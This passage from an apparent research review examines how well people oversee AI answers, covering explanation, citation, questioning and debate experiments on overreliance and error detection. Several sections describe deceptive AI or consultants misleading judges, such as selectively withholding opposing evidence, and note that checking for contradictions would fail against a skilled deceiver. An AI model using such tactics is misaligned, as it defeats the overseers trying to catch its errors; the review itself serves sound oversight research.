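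Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some groups it also highlighted a path to the suggested exit, and the path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, improved accuracy. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall takes much less time than solving a maze that large.

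The researchers then made the same information harder to use by writing the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right, down") instead of drawing it on the maze. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the list than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. The researchers also made errors easier to see by coloring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. No one accepted a wrong suggestion with this version, but only 15 people saw it.

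In another experiment, with 114 people, each correct maze paid either one cent or 50 cents, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. As a rough calculation, if the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right exit, checking earns an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. If the AI were wrong only one time in fifty, checking would earn just one extra cent on average, even at the higher rate. Someone who stops checking a very reliable AI may therefore be making a sensible choice for herself, even if an undetected error would seriously harm other people.

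These experiments are good evidence that overreliance isn't a fixed human weakness. But they gave explanations an unusual advantage, because a wrong exit could never come with a valid path, so anyone who followed the line carefully would find the fault. In the other experiments, the language models could support a false answer with an invented fact, and a reader could follow every step of the argument without finding anything wrong.

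*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that it matters little whether they describe how the AI really reached it. The paper compares a useful explanation to the certificates that computer scientists use for hard search problems. One such problem is to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. Finding such a coloring may take an enormous search, but anyone given one can check it by going through the links once.

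Even when a valid certificate would prove an answer right, an invalid one may not prove it wrong. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and shows a path that goes through a wall, there may still be another way out. In the experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a bad path was a reason to look for a different exit. In other tasks, an overseer who finds a bad argument still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong.

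To support their case, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in those five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they could not credit the explanations with producing this result. However, Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves, and they acknowledge that whether an explanation "allows verification" is a matter of degree. Two of the five successes also involved interactive explanations, so those two don't show what a fixed text can do.

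Their argument also implies that some readers can check an explanation that others can't. In the exam experiment, when people saw only the AI's answer, those who said they knew the solution at once judged it correctly 80% of the time, while those who said they couldn't solve the problem managed 47%, about what guessing would produce. With a one-sided explanation, the figures were 77% and 51%. The explanation was little help to people who didn't know the subject and had no means of testing it.

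### Sources and cited evidence

For factual questions, the closest equivalent to a highlighted path is a quotation or link that the reader can check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Sources were the only addition that clearly improved both figures. Participants spent half a minute longer on wrong answers that came with sources, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because a source contradicted it.

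However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source in their four chances. Participants rejected wrong answers 37% of the time when they opened a source, compared with 24% when they didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when the model's answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented sources might only make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

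Adding an explanation seems to weaken the protection that sources give. In one experiment, the detection rate was 31.8% with sources alone and 23.1% with sources and an explanation. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy on ChatGPT's errors also fell, from 54% with the passages alone to 43% when people also saw its explanation. People who saw both spent slightly longer on each claim than people who had only the passages, so they hadn't simply skipped the passages.

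In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues (2026) also found that people looked at evidence less often when they had an explanation, but turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is a sensible way to save effort if readers can tell when an explanation is bad. If they can't, they have no reason to open the evidence that would expose the error.

Evidence inside the explanation can also help, according to *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). The study ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. For some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 81%, better than they could have done by always picking the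 better of their two AI teammates.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, one AI agreed with the players' first answer with 95% confidence, while the other proposed a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question. They could check the explanation against the question in seconds, much as the maze-solvers could check a path against the walls.

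The wrong answers that teams abandoned were usually their own, so this is mainly evidence that such explanations help people accept good advice, and weaker evidence about whether they help people reject bad advice. Gor and colleagues also did not vary the explanations, so an AI may have cited clues more often on questions where it had good grounds for its answer.

They then compared which features of an explanation predicted a right answer and which predicted the players' choices. Whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, predicted correctness 76% of the time, and the coherence of its reasoning did so 72% of the time. The players' choices followed more superficial features, such as quotations and wording similar to the question's. Only the use of evidence ranked highly as a predictor of both correctness and the players' choices. If developers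 trained models to persuade such readers, the models could learn to add quotations without becoming more accurate.

### Making people think before they accept

A designer can change what people have to do before accepting an explanation, instead of improving the explanation itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are steps in an interface that push people to think for themselves, such as a delay before the AI's explanation appears. In a task about the nutritional content of meals in photographs, these steps significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing people only the AI's advice and an explanation.

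People also followed the AI's correct advice less often, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note in their summary of the experiment. Bo, Wan and Anderson reported a similar pattern in 2025 for advice from language models. According to Palod and colleagues, the measures they tested reduced overreliance but did not make people better at relying on the AI only when they should. Such measures may therefore mainly make people more reluctant to accept any of the AI's advice, which can still be worthwhile if missed errors would do serious harm.

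In the quiz tournaments, players had to commit to an answer before they saw what the AI systems proposed, which is a strong forcing step. They kept 98% of their right answers afterwards. But when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 61% of the time. Thinking first gave people a view to compare with the AI's, but also one to defend. No group saw the AI's answers straight away, so the tournaments can't show how much difference the forcing step made.

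Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing people to think disproportionately helped those with a high Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. That is discouraging for oversight, because the people least inclined to check an answer need the help most. Making answers easier to check may not have the same drawback. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of a highlighted path in the largest mazes depended on this trait. In an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes, the path made less difference to people with a high Need for Cognition.

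People also gave lower ratings to the designs that helped them more. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, they performed best with the interfaces that they liked and trusted least. The pattern was weaker in the other experiments. In the exam study, people called the one-sided explanation helpful most often, in 83% of cases, but it led them to accept the most wrong answers. They accepted the fewest with the two-sided explanation, which they found helpful in 72% of cases. Kim and colleagues had people rate from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. Wrong answers scored 3.9 with sources alone and 5.5 with an explanation alone, yet people rejected nearly twice as many of those with sources alone.

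An interface that users dislike doesn't necessarily protect them from the AI's errors. Bare answers got the lowest ratings for justification in that experiment, at 2.8 when the answer was wrong, but people still accepted 78% of the wrong ones. In the exam study, people found reasoning traces the least helpful of the four kinds of explanation, and they accepted as many wrong answers with a trace as with no explanation. Still, in each of these three experiments, a developer who chose the design that users rated highest would have missed the one that best protected them from the AI's errors.

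## Experiments in which people question the AI

People who can question an AI, instead of only reading an explanation, can follow up on the parts they doubt and may find an error that the explanation skipped. Experiments have tested this with chat assistants that explain another program's predictions and with language models questioned about their own answers.

### Explanations on request

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Participants read eleven facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, and made an initial decision. They then saw an AI system's prediction, which was right in seven of the ten cases, and could change their decision.

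One group saw only the prediction. Another could also open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including a ranking of the facts that most influenced the prediction and the smallest change to the application that would have reversed it. Two groups got the same explanations from a chat assistant by picking questions from a menu. For one of these groups, the assistant also compared the person's own reasons with the AI's. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4-based assistant, which retrieved the explanations and put them into words.

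The middle columns of the table cover cases in which a person's first decision disagreed with the prediction.

| What people had besides the prediction | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their decision when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chat with a menu | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
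| Chat that compared reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

People who saw any kind of explanation were much more likely to give up correct decisions than people who saw only the prediction. They also tended to accept more of the good advice, so accuracy hardly changed, and no group matched the AI's own accuracy of 70%. The GPT-4 group spent the longest on the task and kept the fewest correct decisions, significantly fewer than the dashboard group. But these figures rest on only three wrong predictions per person, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group after planning the main comparison.

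He and colleagues conclude that chat gave people slightly more understanding of the system and slightly more trust in it than the dashboard did, but neither difference was statistically significant. People with explanations found the system more understandable and predictable than people without them did. Yet of the groups with explanations, the GPT-4 group was the worst at naming the facts that had driven the predictions. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, but they didn't test for it by asking people to write out how the system worked.

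A smaller experiment tested more directly whether conversation helps people find a model's errors. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, trained a program to predict hourly bike rentals but gave it too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Forty-two people studied charts of how each factor affected the predictions. Half could question a chat assistant based on a language model, and the other half had a fixed list of questions and answers. After practising on 16 cases with feedback, both groups made predictions for new cases without help. They also answered questions about how the program worked and where it went wrong.

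| | Chat assistant | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (bikes) | 101 | 98 | 121 (the program) |
| Right about how the program worked | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Right about where it went wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Both groups beat the program, and conversation made no significant difference. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit, and they made little use of the help they had. People may have beaten the program mainly because they know when other people cycle and because the feedback showed them where it failed. An overseer who asks an AI about an unfamiliar subject has neither such knowledge nor such feedback.

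Other comparisons of interactive and fixed explanations have had mixed results. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), people who got explanations through a dialogue scored higher on a test of how well they understood a model, but didn't feel they understood it better. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), 18 machine learning experts judged whether an image classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Those who could direct the classifier's attention to parts of a picture and see its new prediction were right 73.6% of the time, and those with a fixed explanation 72.7%. Dialogue may teach people something about how a model works, but none of these experiments shows that it helps them catch the model's mistakes.

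### The first encouraging result

The participant who misjudged the leadership experiment, in the first example of questioning above, took part in the study by Bowman and colleagues. The study's overall results were much better than that conversation suggests. Participants questioned a chat assistant about four-option multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU contains exam questions from high school to professional level, and QuALITY contains questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, but the assistant had the full text.

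| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting method tested | 66% | 67% |
| Person questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four such people | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The human-model pairs scored about ten points higher than the model's best result alone, and much higher than the people alone. Bowman and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models, but they did not think simple conversation would be enough to oversee more capable models.

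Only five people worked on each set of questions, and the researchers excluded one person from each set for outperforming the model without help. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but these exclusions also made it harder to see cases where the assistant failed to help. Participants learned the right answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning worked. A real overseer usually can't do this, though the feedback may not have mattered much, because accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average from the first half of the questions to the second.

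Questioning the model also made people more confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% and accuracy from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The calibration gap rose from 6 to 12 points. When the four people's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

On the story questions, confidence rose from 38% to 75% and accuracy from 49% to 77%, and the calibration gap shrank from 17 points to 7. One likely reason is that people could check the assistant's replies against the story. They asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, or searched the text for an unusual term from its reply, such as "radium gun". On the exam questions, they could compare the assistant's replies only with each other and with what they already knew.

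### Why longer conversations went with wrong answers

The participants believed that cross-examining the assistant had helped them. To check this, Recchia and colleagues used the transcripts to count the messages people sent before answering each question. They also had transcripts from an unpublished repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

| Questions | Messages before a right answer | Messages before a wrong answer | Change in odds of being right per extra message |
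|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, original | 4.5 | 5.6 | × 0.93 |
| Exam, repeat | 3.6 | 5.8 | × 0.85 |
| Story, original | 4.5 | 4.5 | no clear change |
| Story, repeat | 4.4 | 4.6 | no clear change |

If an answer has a 75% chance of being right (odds of 3 to 1), five more messages lower that chance to about 68% when each message multiplies the odds by 0.93, and to about 57% when each multiplies them by 0.85. On the original exam questions, people did best when they sent no messages. They were also less likely to be right if they had cleared the conversation at least once, which many of them had recommended doing.

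This doesn't prove that questioning caused people's mistakes. Harder problems could produce the same pattern, because people who struggle ask more and make more mistakes. People may also ask more when they are unsure for other reasons, like the hesitant chatbot users in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise went along with the assistant. For a rough estimate of the score this would produce, suppose people know some answers for certain and guess among the four options on the rest. To score 57% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's direct answer to all the remaining questions, and it is right on 57% of those, they will score 43% + (57% × 57%), or about 76%, close to the 75% that the pairs scored.

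The calculation overstates the gain, because people don't know exactly which questions they can answer correctly, and the ones they can't answer are probably harder for the model too. But it shows that a person and a model together can score much higher than either would alone, without anyone detecting an error in the model's answers. This gain would shrink as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same strategy would add only about two points to its score.

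The strategy would have been little use on the story questions, because people hadn't had time to read the text and so knew few answers in advance. Recchia and colleagues think this is why the number of messages made no difference there. The story questions are therefore still the better evidence that questioning can help, although people also had a way to check the replies in those conversations.

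The existing transcripts could settle part of the dispute. All four people in each group answered the same 100 questions, so researchers could compare people who asked a lot about a question with people who asked little about it. That would control for how difficult each question was, but not for how much each person already knew about it.

### When people stop as soon as they have decided

Recchia and colleagues then designed an experiment in which people could seldom rely on their own knowledge. They gave each of 192 people four questions with two options, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The assistant was GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. The researchers had already asked it every question directly, and they chose each person's four so that it had answered three correctly and one incorrectly. They told participants only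 that it was right most of the time.

1. Participants gave the probability of each option before any contact with the assistant.
2. They questioned it however they liked. The instructions passed on the techniques that had seemed useful in the earlier study, such as asking a separate true-or-false question about each option and clearing the conversation in between. Participants could not search the web.
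3. They ended the conversation by pressing a button labelled "All done – I've made my decision". The instructions suggested giving up after 10 to 15 minutes without progress, but people typically took about seven minutes per question.
4. They gave their final probabilities and explained how they had reached them.

This experiment is very close to the satisfaction rule. People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% after them. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting every answer without further questions.

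Participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, which shows some ability to tell them apart. But to be more accurate than someone who accepted every answer this model gave, they would have needed to be more than three times as likely.

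Changes in belief followed a similar pattern. Belief in the model's answer rose by an average of 1.51 in log-odds when the answer was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would end up at 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues had predicted the smaller rise for wrong answers, but on average people still finished a conversation more convinced of a false answer than they had been before it.

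Part of that rise is reasonable. Someone with no opinion who learns the model's answer and knows the model is right three times in four should move from even odds to 3 to 1, whether or not the answer is right. Compared with this benchmark, people moved further towards right answers and less far towards wrong ones, as they should if the conversations were informative. But these are averages, and some people moved much further in the wrong direction. Enough of them turned against right answers to cancel the benefit of catching errors.

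The researchers told half the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became much more accurate. These participants were not clearly more accurate than the others.

### Reading both sides before asking

Before questioning the assistant, half the participants also read two arguments it had written, one for each option. The instructions pointed out that at least one argument had to be flawed, since only one option could be right.

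People who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer, multiplying the odds they gave it by about 2.9 on average, compared with 5.0 for the others. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. An exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

This result is more hopeful than that of the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, where people who read arguments for both sides rejected more wrong verdicts but also more right ones. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss when the model was right. The arguments may have helped because they gave people specific objections to raise to the model's answer. They also kept people from knowing at first which answer the model preferred, so participants didn't start by reading a one-sided case.

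However, the group without the arguments had better Brier scores (0.33 compared with 0.38). The Brier score is based on the squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues explain that this group was more confident in the assistant and usually followed it, which improved their scores because the assistant was usually right. Judging the two methods by their Brier scores would therefore have favored the one that left people more dependent on the model.

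### The conversations that beat a wrong answer

The researchers also read the 72 conversations after which people gave the right answer although the model had originally been wrong.

| What had happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions or useful information | 40 |
| The assistant itself supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
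| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant consulted another source, against the rules | 1 |

In the 20 cases in the second row, the assistant gave people a different answer from the one it had given the researchers, because of the question's wording or chance variation, and did not openly contradict itself afterwards. People therefore didn't have to detect a wrong answer. Asking again can be useful because the answer may change in this way, but these cases make people look better at resisting wrong answers than they were.

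The 40 cases in the first row are the best evidence for free questioning. Some participants caught the assistant contradicting itself and stopped trusting its answer. Others pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions. These cases make up only about a fifth of the 192 errors, even with an assistant that contradicted itself fairly often. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was skilled at deception or had consistent false beliefs.

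They also tested whether any participant's way of questioning could work as a method for others. They gave GPT-3.5 one conversation from each participant on the relevant topic, told it to imitate that style of questioning, and tested it on 72 new questions. Imitating the most successful participant raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. That participant's conversations were long, and the researchers think this helped mainly by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer. Some of the gain will also be luck, because this was the best result from 192 attempts.

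Some questions may even make people less accurate. In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned two AI agents, one of which was deceptive, and tried to identify the deceptive one. In 37% of the sessions, the player accused an agent outright, for instance by telling it that it was lying. Those players were right 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 60.2% for the others. An accusation gives the agent a chance to deny it convincingly, and a player who accuses an agent may already have stopped testing other possibilities. But players may also have made accusations when they were stuck, so the comparison doesn't show that the accusations caused the errors. The most common tactic, putting the same questions to both agents, didn't significantly improve players' accuracy either.

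### Twenty minutes of research instead of questions

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues replaced the conversation with web research. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions each, on much the same subjects as before, over several weeks. For each question, people first gave their probabilities. They then read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48, and gave their probabilities again. After searching the web for about 20 minutes without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities.

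Half of them also received six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of the verb in each option.

| What people had | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its suggested questions and web research | 73% |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73% |
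| GPT-4's answer accepted every time | 75% |

After their research, participants were about as accurate as if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without reading it. The ten people who worked without AI did about as well on average, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers seems to have moved people's accuracy closer to GPT-4's, raising the scores of weaker participants and lowering those of stronger ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the group without AI was so small and the researchers recruited it separately from the main experiment.

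People moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The reported averages imply that, among people without the suggested questions, the odds they gave the AI's answer rose from start to finish by a factor of about 7 when it was right and about 3.5 when it was wrong. As in the first experiment, the factor was about twice as large for right answers.

But confidence in wrong answers kept growing as participants did their research, even among the 39 people in a second wave whom the researchers offered an extra $15 for each correct answer. The participants' notes suggest why. One person who became surer of a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another looked up the suggested questions one by one and took the results' agreement with the AI as confirmation.

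Finding no objection to an answer is evidence for it only if people would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose people object to 40% of wrong answers and, mistakenly, to 10% of right ones. Finding no objection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which should raise someone's confidence in the answer from 75% to 82%. If they would object to only 15% of wrong answers, the ratio is 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and their confidence should hardly change. In difficult fields like surgery and evidence law, a beginner with 20 minutes may well be closer to the second case.

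The suggested questions did little to help. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions GPT-4 wrote for its 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. People who received the questions moved as far towards wrong answers as people who did not, but less far towards right ones. In the first wave, their accuracy was slightly lower (72% compared with 74%).

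Questions may work better when they make people reason for themselves. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which an AI asked users questions about its own answers to prompt their reasoning, which made them better at recognising flawed claims.

Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on two-option questions with lay judges, and they don't draw conclusions about scalable oversight in general from their results. They expect that experts, or people using stronger methods, might show less confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

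### Separating the answer from the questioning

People gave the second set of probabilities after reading GPT-4's answer but before starting their research, so the effect of the answer can be separated from that of the research. Among people without the suggested questions, seeing the answer multiplied the odds they gave the correct option by about 1.5 on average over all the questions. Research had a larger effect, multiplying those odds by a further 2.2.

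People's belief in a wrong answer should rise when they first see it, because the AI is usually right and they can't yet tell this case from the others. After that, if they weigh the evidence correctly, their average log-odds on a false claim should fall or stay level, because the running product of likelihood ratios then averages no more than 1. In this experiment the average log-odds rose, so people were probably overweighting what they found.

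Part of the rise during research may have been people correcting for having trusted GPT-4 too little at first. The averages suggest that when people first saw an answer, they roughly doubled the odds they gave it, whereas GPT-4's record would have justified tripling them. The experiment also included only 12 wrong answers, and any misleading web pages about those questions would have affected everyone.

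The first experiment had no such intermediate measurement, and nobody in the second questioned the AI, so neither shows what questioning adds once a person has seen the answer.

### Who decides when to stop

No published experiment appears to randomly assign who decides when the questioning ends. In the free-questioning experiment, all participants chose when to stop, so there was no comparison group with a fixed stopping point. He et al. required people to look at two kinds of explanation before leaving a chat, but this minimum applied to all the chat groups.

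The two waves of the web research experiment come closest to providing a comparison. The 67 people in the first wave had to use the full 20 minutes, and if they reached a conclusion early, they had to spend the remaining time checking claims in the AI's answer that they had not yet looked into. People in the second wave could stop once they felt as confident as they were going to get, which is almost identical to the satisfaction rule.

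| | First wave: full 20 minutes | Second wave: could stop early |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without suggested questions | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy with suggested questions | 72% | 75% |

Letting people stop early did no visible harm. But the researchers did not assign people to the waves at random, and the second wave also had the $15 bonus for each correct answer, which could have offset any harm. The figures also come from web research, where further searching can turn up an independent source, rather than from conversation with the AI whose answer is in doubt.

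A cleaner experiment would pair participants. One person in each pair would question the AI about a claim until satisfied, and the other would have to ask the same number of questions about the same claim. If the people who chose when to stop accepted more wrong answers, the cause would be stopping when satisfied. If both groups accepted wrong answers equally often, and more often than people who asked no questions, the cause would be the questioning itself.

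## Debate experiments with human judges

In a debate, an opponent helps the judge find errors that a person questioning a single AI would have to find alone. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, using people in every role, and let the judge decide when she had heard enough. They also penalized the judge for each further round, so their results show how well people judge after choosing when to stop and whether they stop at a sensible point.

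### The hidden story

The questions came from QuALITY, the set of story questions that Bowman and colleagues also used, but these judges couldn't open the stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The researchers picked questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Because the stories were fiction, judges had little basis for choosing an answer at first. In 91% of the debates, they began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

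Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

1. The judge read the question and gave the probability of each answer.
2. Two debaters, who could read the whole story, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Each had 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted verbatim quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine.
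3. The judge replied with questions, demands or her reading of the dispute, and gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see.
4. She then ended the debate or paid for another round, in which the debaters answered in turn.

Consultants worked alone and could write twice as much as a single debater, so the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate. After each session everyone learned the right answer, and the group met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. These judges therefore had far more practice and feedback than most overseers get.

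### What the judge's score rewards

The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. One who puts 99% on the right answer loses almost nothing, but one who puts 99% on the wrong answer loses 6.6 points. The score didn't affect her hourly pay, but it decided her place on a leaderboard.

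To see when another round raises her expected score, suppose she believes one answer has probability *q* and reports that number. Leaving the penalty aside, her expected score if she stops is *q* log₂(*q*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). This equals −*H*(*q*), where *H* is the entropy, her remaining uncertainty in bits. Reporting any other probability would lower her expected score.

If she pays for one more round, she will end up with some new probability *q*′ and expects to score −*H*(*q*′), averaged over what she might hear, minus 0.05. She should therefore continue when

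*H*(*q*) − average *H*(*q*′) > 0.05,

that is, when she expects the round to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty. A series of rounds is worth buying if it removes more than 0.05 bits for each round she expects to use.

| Judge's confidence | Uncertainty left (bits) | Share a further round must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5% |
| 75% | 0.81 | 6% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 17% |
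| 99% | 0.08 | 62% |

The penalty for each extra round is small. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of her answer and thinks another round has an eight-in-nine chance of making her 95% sure and a one-in-nine chance of putting her back to 50%. The round would reduce her uncertainty by 0.10 bits on average, which is twice the penalty. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty so that judges would continue until they were very confident or had stopped learning anything.

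This instruction is much more exact than the satisfaction rule, but the judge still has to estimate the value of another round from her own confidence. In the human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. An answer with an 88% chance of being right leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty, but a judge who feels 99% sure believes that only 0.08 bits remain. If another round would remove a fifth of the uncertainty, its actual value is about 0.11 bits, but she estimates it at less than 0.02. She therefore stops too early by the instruction's own standard.

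Overconfidence lowers a judge's score only after she turns out to be wrong, which doesn't help her when she is deciding. The researchers suspect that effort was also a problem, since the scoring formula didn't account for the time judges spent reading and answering another round.

### More rounds and worse judgments

| Session | Number | Accuracy | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score |
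|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Judges questioned human consultants for longer than they questioned human debaters and saw more of the story (5.8% compared with 3.5%), but they were right less often. The difference in accuracy was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy several months into the project, when the group of participants had changed. The difference remained just significant when they allowed for differences between judges.

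Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If about half the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed roughly 88% of the honest ones. A judge's acceptance of a consultant's answer then had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 (0.88/0.40). Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, a ratio of 5.25 (0.84/0.16), so one debate verdict gave slightly more evidence than two independent acceptances in consultancy.

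The average score in human consultancy was −1.24, worse than the −1 that a judge would have got for answering 50–50 at the start. The length penalty explains only about 0.2 of this, so the average would have been slightly below −1 even without it. Judges were right 74% of the time but scored this badly because they made confident mistakes. A judge who reported 74% every time would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. If she reported 95% instead, she would gain 0.36 points when she was right but lose an extra 2.4 when she was wrong.

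Judges did learn something from the consultancies, since 74% accuracy is well above chance, but they became more confident than what they had learned justified. Each round also lowered their score by 0.05 points, for an average gain of about 0.01 bits. In human debates the average gain was 0.09 bits, well above the penalty. Averages can hide a valuable first round followed by several useless ones, but by these figures judges questioned too much in consultancy and may have questioned too little in debate.

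With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so as a consultant, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer. They could often catch a dishonest consultant in an obvious lie or get it to make a good case for the other answer. An honest consultant gave them no such signal, so they remained somewhat unsure. GPT-4 also debated poorly, repeating its quotations and seldom responding to its opponent's points. Michael and colleagues expect better models to behave more like their human experts, which would make consultancy less reliable and debate more reliable.

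### One question, two outcomes

The transcripts show what an opponent can add. One question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold weapons to two Cuban agents. The right answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own scheme, and the wrong answer was that he wanted the agents to make trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater had an excellent quotation in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". The honest debater quoted a passage about the Cubans' arrest, but after the opening statements the judge was 70% sure of the wrong answer. If she had stopped there, she would have scored about −1.8. Instead, she asked both debaters for more evidence, and after the second round she moved to 60% for the right answer. She then asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. In the third round, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves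 an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car, and another in which a captain reports that the car and invoice have been found. The judge moved to 99%, noting that the other debater had not contested this evidence.

In the consultancy, a consultant defended the wrong answer with the same quotation. The judge asked what someone arguing for the other answer would cite. The consultant admitted that the Cubans had been caught with weapons, but never quoted the passage about leaving the invoice in the car. The judge asked for the opening of the story, its ending, a plot summary and more evidence of Pashkov's intentions. After eleven replies, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that the consultant might be hiding something.

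The researchers selected these transcripts to illustrate their point, so they don't show how often this happens. But the consultancy judge asked for the opposing evidence, so the judge was neither lazy nor credulous. That question is diagnostic if the consultant answers it fully, but this consultant answered it selectively. The debate judge didn't have to know that there was an invoice to ask about.

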